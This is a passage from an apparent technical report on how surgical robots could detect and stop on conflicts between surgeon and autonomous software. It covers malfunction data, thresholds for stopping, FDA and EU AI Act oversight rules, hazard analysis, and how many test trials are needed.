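*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) analysed 66,651 reports to the same database from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons performed an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. Two other recent analyses do not rely on FDA reports alone. *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (Pham, 2025) summarises a study by Marco Paciotti that used Intuitive's own data on all 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations.

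| Analysis | Conversions per 100,000 operations | Abandoned or rescheduled per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, FDA reports, 2000–2013 | 45 | 15 |
| Hsieh and Huang, FDA reports, 2015–2025 | 22 | 2 |
| Pham, Intuitive's data, 2022 | 50 | 70 |
| Paciotti and colleagues, pooled studies | 90 (after malfunctions) | Not reported |

All four analyses show that a robot rarely fails badly enough to change the operation. But their rates differ widely, especially for abandoned operations, where Intuitive's rate is more than 30 times the rate in recent FDA reports. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, for example if Intuitive counts operations that the team cancelled before the first incision. Underreporting probably explains much of the rest.

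In Intuitive's data for 2022, 2.45% of operations, or about 45,000, had at least one alert that required troubleshooting. Even if every conversion and abandoned operation followed such an alert, the surgeon would still have finished with the robot in about 95% of the operations that had one.

Newer or less common robots tend to do worse. Hsieh and Huang found that reported conversions were 9.4 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as with the X and Xi. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo™ RAS* records 17 errors in 132 operations at one hospital, eight of them in the first nine operations. A full restart contributed to one operation lasting more than six hours. A hospital that introduced a conflict lock would probably see a similar run of stops at first, so it could begin with operations in which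 a delay does little harm.

How much a stop disrupts an operation also depends on the type of surgery. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found that hardware failures during surgery made up 304 of 546 reported events with hip replacement robots. But a hip surgeon is already working through an open incision and can often continue with manual tools, while a surgeon at a console across the room has more to do before continuing by hand.

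### Interruptions and repeated alarms

Most stops would be short, so the main harm might be distraction. The evidence on whether interruptions harm patients is mixed. *Associations of flow disruptions with patient, staff, and process outcomes* followed 61 robotic prostate removals at one hospital. Interruptions were frequent but had no significant link with complications and no link with the length of the operation. Equipment problems did increase the staff's workload. A study this small could easily have missed a modest increase in complications.

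*Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2025 review, covers seven studies of interruptions and reports that they were common and made outcomes worse. Those studies defined and counted interruptions differently, so their results are hard to combine. Keenan and colleagues cite an association between interruptions, including system reboots, and surgical errors in bowel and gynaecological operations. Difficult operations probably cause more of both, so the association does not show that interruptions caused the errors.

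*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* (Wong and Crowe, 2023) identifies the surgeon's separation from the patient and the rest of the team as the main source of interruptions. A lock would make this separation more of a problem, because the surgeon at the console could not see which arm an assistant was touching and would have to direct someone else to turn the release tool.

Alarms add to the team's load. *What do nurses experience in communication when assisting in robotic surgery* describes robot alerts as unavoidable interruptions, because safety rules require the team to act on them immediately. But people who hear many alarms become less sensitive to them and start to ignore them or respond late, as *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* describes among anaesthesia staff. A false stop may therefore do more harm when the team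 has already had several.

Good instructions can make each stop shorter and easier to handle. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, randomly assigned 31 surgeons and trainees to solve simulated da Vinci Xi faults with or without a checklist. The checklist cut the time to resolve the third fault by 43% and reduced participants' workload. A similar checklist for a conflict lock could first have the team check whether the jaws are holding anything and whether an artery is clamped.

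### Pauses in the humanoid-robot operations

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often a team paused an experimental humanoid robot during surgery on two live pigs in California. A surgeon teleoperated the robot, which held ordinary keyhole instruments, and removed the pigs' gallbladders.

| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
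| Active time at the console | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Pauses under 1 minute | 7 | 4 |
| Pauses over 3 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Times the team recalibrated or repositioned the robot | 8 | 4 |

The short pauses were for tasks such as cleaning the camera, which also interrupt ordinary keyhole surgery. The five long pauses added at least 15 minutes to the 88 minutes of active control. The team paused to recalibrate when the picture deteriorated, an instrument behaved unexpectedly, the surgeon asked for it, or the point where an instrument entered the body had shifted too far. They held the instruments still during these pauses and checked the system before continuing.

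Breathing and a slow drift of the robot's base caused the shifts in the entry point, so the point can keep moving while a lock holds the arm still. If the robot resumed after several minutes using the old position, its first movement could strain the abdominal wall. It should therefore measure the entry point again before it restarts.

Neither operation needed conversion to another technique. The second pig had a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, but Liang and colleagues do not link either to the pauses. The surgeons and trainees still considered the interruptions a major limitation that engineers would have to fix before the robot could operate on people.

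### When a stop is worth its cost

The robot has to weigh the cost of a stop against the harm of continuing. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that there is a real conflict. Let H be the harm if the robot continues through a real conflict, and C the cost of stopping when there is none. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The robot should therefore stop when:

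p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + H)

If H is 100 times C, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. This might apply to an empty instrument near an artery, where a false stop delays the operation by a few seconds. If stopping is itself dangerous and C is a fifth of H, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. This might apply to a grasper holding a bleeding vessel.

The same alarm can therefore justify a stop in one place and not in another. In the earlier example, about 9% of stops were justified, which is above the 1% threshold but below the 17% one.

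A 1% threshold is less sensitive than it sounds. If a conflict begins in one of every 100 hour-long operations, the chance that one begins in any given second is 1 in 360,000. Raising that chance to 1% takes evidence that is about 3,600 times as likely during a conflict as during normal operation. Raising it to 17% takes evidence that is 72,000 times as likely.

The formula makes two generous assumptions: a stop prevents all the harm from a real conflict, and it costs nothing when the conflict is real. But a stop costs time and may strain tissue either way, and it may come too late. If stopping always costs C and prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the rule becomes:

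p > C / (e × H)

With C at a fifth of H and e at 1, the threshold rises from 17% to 20%. If the stop prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 40%, and if it prevents a fifth or less, stopping is never worthwhile. A slow detector therefore needs stronger evidence to justify a stop, because a later stop prevents less harm, but it may be slow because that evidence takes time to collect.

Nobody appears to have measured C or H for conflicts between a surgeon and software. The data on da Vinci alerts allow only a crude guess at how long a stop would take. If 95% of stops took one minute to clear and 5% took 26 minutes, as in the Japanese case, the average would be about 2.2 minutes, and the rare long stops would make up more than half of that. A conflict lock might clear faster because the robot would not be faulty. Weighing minutes of delay against a cut artery is a value judgement,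 which surgeons and patients should make with the engineers.

### Warn, slow, hold or lock

Instead of locking, the robot can respond more mildly by warning the team, slowing the instrument, or holding it briefly and resuming once the evidence of a conflict is gone. A warning is the mildest of these responses, and Medtronic already has clearance for an instrument alert that only notifies the team.

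Each response has its own cost, Cᵢ, and prevents its own share of the harm, eᵢ. The robot should choose the response with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = Cᵢ + p × (1 − eᵢ) × H

The table shows the result for invented values, with H set at 100.

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Best choice once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.1 | 30% | 0.3% |
| Slow | 0.5 | 60% | 1.3% |
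| Hold | 2 | 80% | 7.5% |
| Lock | 10 | 95% | 53% |

When the probability of a conflict is 9%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 9. A hold reduces this to 3.8, while a lock raises it to about 10.5. With these values, the robot should lock only when a conflict is more likely than not, and most of its responses should be milder.

The order of responses changes when holding the instrument still is dangerous. If the instrument is pulling on a vessel, and this adds 18 to the cost of both a hold and a lock, slowing down is the best response until the probability reaches about 79%. Letting the stopped instrument yield to gentle force could lower that threshold by making the stop less harmful.

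Alarm fatigue also changes the order. If the team ignored most warnings, so that a warning prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 30%, the robot should skip the warning and slow down as soon as the probability exceeded about 0.8%. Warnings are therefore useful only if they are rare enough that people keep responding to them.

A stop can also do more harm the longer it lasts. With a kidney's artery clamped, a ten-second hold does almost no harm, but a ten-minute hold uses up a third of the half hour available. If a hold has not resolved the disagreement within a few seconds, the robot should therefore return control of the instrument to the surgeon, as it would after a veto.

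## What regulators and standards require, and how a lock is tested

A manufacturer that adds a conflict lock to a surgical robot must show that the lock prevents more harm than it causes. Some of the rules for showing this are law, and others are recommendations.

In the United States, a manufacturer needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell a surgical robot. Most have obtained it by showing that their robot is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. Manufacturers must also control their design process and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency would like to see, but a manufacturer may offer other evidence if that satisfies the law. In the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the robot against the Medical Device Regulation.

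### The FDA's draft guidance and workshop

The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices under 24 September 2026. The insurer Medmarc reports in *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) that it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) describes the 50-page draft's criteria for system stability, latency, the control of instrument motion and position, software, clinical data, training and other areas. Measurements of unintended motion and stopping distance would belong with the criteria for motion control.

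The draft covers teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and those with a console outside the operating room, although the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. It is unclear whether the draft covers a robot that moves by itself while a surgeon watches, because such a robot is both supervised and autonomous. Shared control from a console in the same room fits the scope more clearly. The boundary matters because only a robot whose software issues its own motion commands needs a conflict lock.

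The US government is paying for robots outside the draft's scope. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). On 23 November, the manufacturers' association AdvaMed urged the agency to make the draft more risk-based and less prescriptive (Targeted News Service). None of these requests concerns disagreement between surgeon and software. The FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include surgical robots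 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss how to evaluate the benefits and risks of such devices, along with terminology, technical considerations and future policy. No account of the discussion seemed to have appeared by 5 December. The topics suggest that the agency is still gathering views on autonomous robots and is some way from setting requirements for them.

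### Safety after a single fault

IEC 60601-1, the general international standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to be single-fault safe, meaning that it must not create an unacceptable risk if one protective measure fails or one abnormal condition arises. For example, a robot might have two position sensors on each joint and stop when they disagree. One sensor can then fail without sending the arm off course, because the robot detects the fault before the other is likely to fail too.

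The standard also requires an emergency stop to latch, meaning that once someone presses it, the device stays disabled until a person takes a different, deliberate action. The stop must also not create a new hazard. This could be hard to guarantee when a robot is holding a bleeding vessel, since an emergency stop on the da Vinci Si may weaken the robot's grip.

IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, adapts the general standard to robotically assisted surgical equipment. *Design for Interpretability* (Fiazza and Fiorini, 2021) cites it as an example of a standard for a robot's mechanical and operational safety, and argues that an autonomous robot also needs a standard for its decisions. Standards are voluntary in principle, but following them is the usual way to satisfy regulators. The EU's Medical Device Regulation itself requires reducing the risks from a single fault.

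The surgeon and the software can conflict without any fault in the system. The single-fault rule still applies to the lock, because a detector that has failed silently no longer protects the patient.

Suppose a detector fails silently about once in 1,000 operations. If the hospital tests it once every 300 operations, the detector will be out of action for an average of about 14% of operations. Testing it before every operation reduces this to about 0.05%. The test could feed the detector a recorded conflict and check that the robot locks. A regular "healthy" signal from the detector's computer would not be enough to show that the detector works, because it can keep running with a threshold set so high that it never triggers.

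### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with a person's power to stop software. Article 14, as published in 2024, requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override its output. That person must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

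The article does not specify how fast the system must stop, whether the stop must latch, or who may reset it. It also does not define a safe state for each kind of machine. A grasper pulling on a vessel, for example, may be safer yielding gently than holding still.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by then will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which might affect robots sold to public hospitals.

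The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body and either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the amendment narrowed "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A neural network that detects conflicts and locks the robot would fit this definition well. A fixed limit that engineers set might not count as AI, since the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A manufacturer could therefore face more requirements for a learned detector than for a fixed limit that does the same job.

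According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved in the decision, so having a surgeon in charge does not by itself exempt a robot from that classification.

Device manufacturers may still avoid some of the rules. The amendment added a provision, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide on the details. The provision covers Articles 9 to 15, so the Commission could limit the oversight and stop requirements of Article 14.

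In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that other industrial products won an exemption and medical devices did not. The Commission had proposed a larger change in December 2025. It would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of regulated products, where most high-risk requirements would not apply directly, according to *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026). This reform is not yet law, but the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on it on 3 December 2026. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee supports removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and wants the Commission to write rules suited to medical AI.

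Technical standards are also late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament, only one has been published so far for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard for how an AI system should respond to a stop.

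None of these US, European or international rules appears to require a robot to detect conflict between surgeon and software. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that a person can stop the system, but it doesn't require the system to detect when a person objects. Manufacturers must, however, identify foreseeable hazards and reduce the risks, so one that finds dangerous conflicts in its own analysis must address them. It could make the robot lock, slow down or wait for approval of each cut.

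### Turning unsafe actions into design rules

Testing a lock starts with a hazard analysis on paper. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes one for MammoBot, a research robot that holds patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray. Staff can't support the patient themselves because of the radiation. MammoBot has two arms with force sensors at the wrists, and it tracks the patient's posture with thermal sensors.

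The team first mapped the whole procedure with clinicians, engineers and patient representatives, then used two methods to look for hazards. SHARD examines each step with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" covers a robot that moves when nobody has asked it to, and "value" covers excessive force or a misread sensor. STPA treats people and software as controllers and looks for situations in which their commands would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, or wrong in its timing or duration.

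Many of the hazards arose because people and machines acted at the wrong time or had wrong information about each other's state, not because a component broke. Stefanakos and colleagues turned these hazards into requirements that restrict what the robot can do, so that safety relies less on perfect human timing. For example, an X-ray taken before the patient is in position is unsafe, so MammoBot's interlocks permit an exposure only after the system has verified the patient's posture, confirmed that it is ready and received the radiographer's approval. The patient or radiographer can also halt the arms by voice or through the controls, and a separate hardware stop disables the motors.

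The same guide words can produce rules for a conflict lock. The entries below are illustrations and do not come from the mammography study.

| Guide word | What could go wrong | Possible design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The surgeon pulls back, but the detector misses the conflict | A pedal pauses the software without involving the detector |
| Commission | The robot locks during a routine correction | Unless there is immediate danger, the robot tries a brief hold before a full lock |
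| Early | The robot resumes before the team has found the cause | The stop latches, and a reset discards the old plan |
| Late | The instrument crosses the safety margin before it stops | The software's speed may not exceed the remaining margin divided by the total stopping time |
| Value | The detector uses an old scale setting and misjudges the surgeon's command | The robot permits shared control only after the console and detector confirm the same settings |

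The rule for late stops sets a speed limit that engineers can test. If the margin is 2 millimetres and the robot needs 1.06 seconds to detect a conflict and stop, the software may move the instrument at no more than about 1.9 millimetres per second.

STPA would add hazards from the surgeon's side. A surgeon who believes the software is paused may relax their grip on the controls just as it resumes. A suitable rule would require the surgeon's main display to show who is in control, and the software to resume only after the surgeon has acknowledged the change.

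The results of an analysis done on paper depend on the imagination of the people who do it, and they apply only if the finished robot matches the design. Stefanakos and colleagues studied an early prototype, so they could not show that their rules had prevented any injuries.

Fiazza and Fiorini also propose that certifiers check whether the robot's fallback behaviour after any given error is predictable, and whether the robot logs enough data to reconstruct each decision and the information it gave the surgeon. For a lock, the log should include the surgeon's and the AI's commands, the sensor readings, the detector's score and the time of each stop and reset. Such logs could eventually show how often real conflicts occur.

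They are sceptical of relying on a person to watch a robot for hours, and suggest that the robot should alert the surgeon at specific moments instead. A conflict detector could provide some of those alerts. But they argue that surgeons should not be expected to correct a decision assigned to the machine unless the machine breaks the agreed terms of its role. If this discouraged surgeons from stopping a robot on suspicion alone, it would be hard to reconcile with a surgeon's veto and with Article 14.

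### Creating conflicts on a bench

Real conflicts are probably too rare to test a lock by waiting for them, so engineers have to create them. For example, surgeons can operate on a model while a test program alters the software's commands without warning. The program could reverse a movement, aim for the wrong tube, start a movement too early or close the jaws as the surgeon opens them. It should also leave many movements unaltered and include ordinary corrections, because otherwise a lock that stopped the robot every time would get a perfect score.

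The team needs a record of each trial that doesn't depend on the robot's own system. A camera could measure how far the tip travelled after the conflict began, and a force sensor under the model could measure the pull on the tissue while the robot was locked. The team would also count missed conflicts and false stops, and check that the robot stayed locked until the reset.

In a separate set of trials, engineers should cause faults in the robot on purpose. They could freeze the camera image, disconnect a force sensor, crash the detector or jam the reset button. They should also test a fault and a conflict together, because a lock that works with a clear image and can detect a frozen one might still miss a conflict in the fraction of a second before it detects the freeze.

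The number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of conflict, three speeds, three types of tissue contact and two levels of visibility give 72 combinations. Testing each one 30 times would take 2,160 trials.

### Models, animals and operations on people

Testers can repeat a trial many times on model organs, but most of these do not bleed or breathe. Trials in live animals include bleeding, breathing, smoke and shifting tissue. They can show whether normal breathing causes false stops and whether a locked grasper strains the tissue it holds. Animal trials are too few to measure rare failures, so they are better for finding new problems than for estimating how often known ones occur.

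Before the lock controls anything in a human patient, the manufacturer could run it in the background. The detector would receive live data and record when it would have stopped the robot, but it would have no control over the robot. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that an FDA paper from August 2026 lists this method, called shadow deployment, among the possible ways to confirm that a device works. The FDA paper concerns generative AI and is not guidance, but the method would suit a lock because the manufacturer could measure false stops without interrupting surgery.

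Shadow deployment reveals less about missed conflicts. If the autonomous software also runs in the background, the surgeon never sees or feels its movements and so cannot object to them. A difference between the software's commands and the surgeon's might then show only that the surgeon chose another good route.

Studies with surgeons are needed to show how they respond to the lock. Researchers would have to include wrong software commands that participants did not expect, since people who know a test is about errors will look for them. They would measure how often surgeons objected, how long they took, and whether they found the cause before resetting the robot. Some sessions should contain several false stops in a row, to test whether surgeons start to reset without checking. The comparison group should have a simple pause pedal and no detector, because a lock is worth its extra complexity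 only if it does better than the pedal.

### How many trials are enough

If a lock fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight trials, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Both SRT-H on pig gallbladders and the kidney robot on its models succeeded eight times out of eight, so their true failure rates could have been that high. (The 63% lower limit on SRT-H's success rate comes from a two-sided interval, which is more cautious and allows a failure rate of up to 37%.)

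For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single failure makes the required number of trials more than half as large again:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A team would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. At two minutes per trial, this would take about 100 hours on a bench. Testing for missed conflicts this way in real operations would be impractical. If one operation in 100 had a conflict, the team would need about 300,000 operations to observe 3,000 conflicts. False stops are easier to count because one could happen in any operation, so 299 operations without a false stop would rule out a rate above one in 100.

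A lock is also likely to pass such a test only if its failure rate is far below the limit. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the lock has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, it can fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials. The manufacturer might do better to plan a longer test that allows a few failures, provided it sets the number of allowed failures in advance. Otherwise it could keep testing after each failure until the results looked good enough.

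If the lock never failed in the bench programme's 2,160 trials, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would be about 0.14%, but the limit for any one of the 72 combinations of conditions, each tested 30 times, would be 9.5%. A lock that missed one conflict in 20 when smoke hides a fast-moving instrument would still have about a 21% chance of passing all 30 of those trials. The overall figure applies to patients only if the mix of conditions in the test resembles that in real operations, so the team should run more trials of the most dangerous combinations and report them separately.

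Trials by the same surgeon also provide less information than independent ones, because each surgeon has habits. A common correction divides the number of trials by:

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of trials per surgeon, and ρ measures how similar one surgeon's results are to each other, from 0 to 1. If 20 surgeons each complete 50 trials and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 1,000 trials provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones. Zero failures would then rule out failure rates above 1.8%, compared with 0.3% if all the trials were independent. If 100 surgeons each completed ten trials instead, zero failures would rule out rates above about 0.6%. For the same total number of trials, recruiting more surgeons therefore gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than having each surgeon repeat the task more often.

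These figures apply to the software version the team tested. Engineers could replay every recorded trial through an updated detector overnight. A replay would be much less useful after an update to the software that moves the instrument, because the surgeons in the recordings were reacting to the old software's movements. The manufacturer would have to repeat the bench trials with surgeons.
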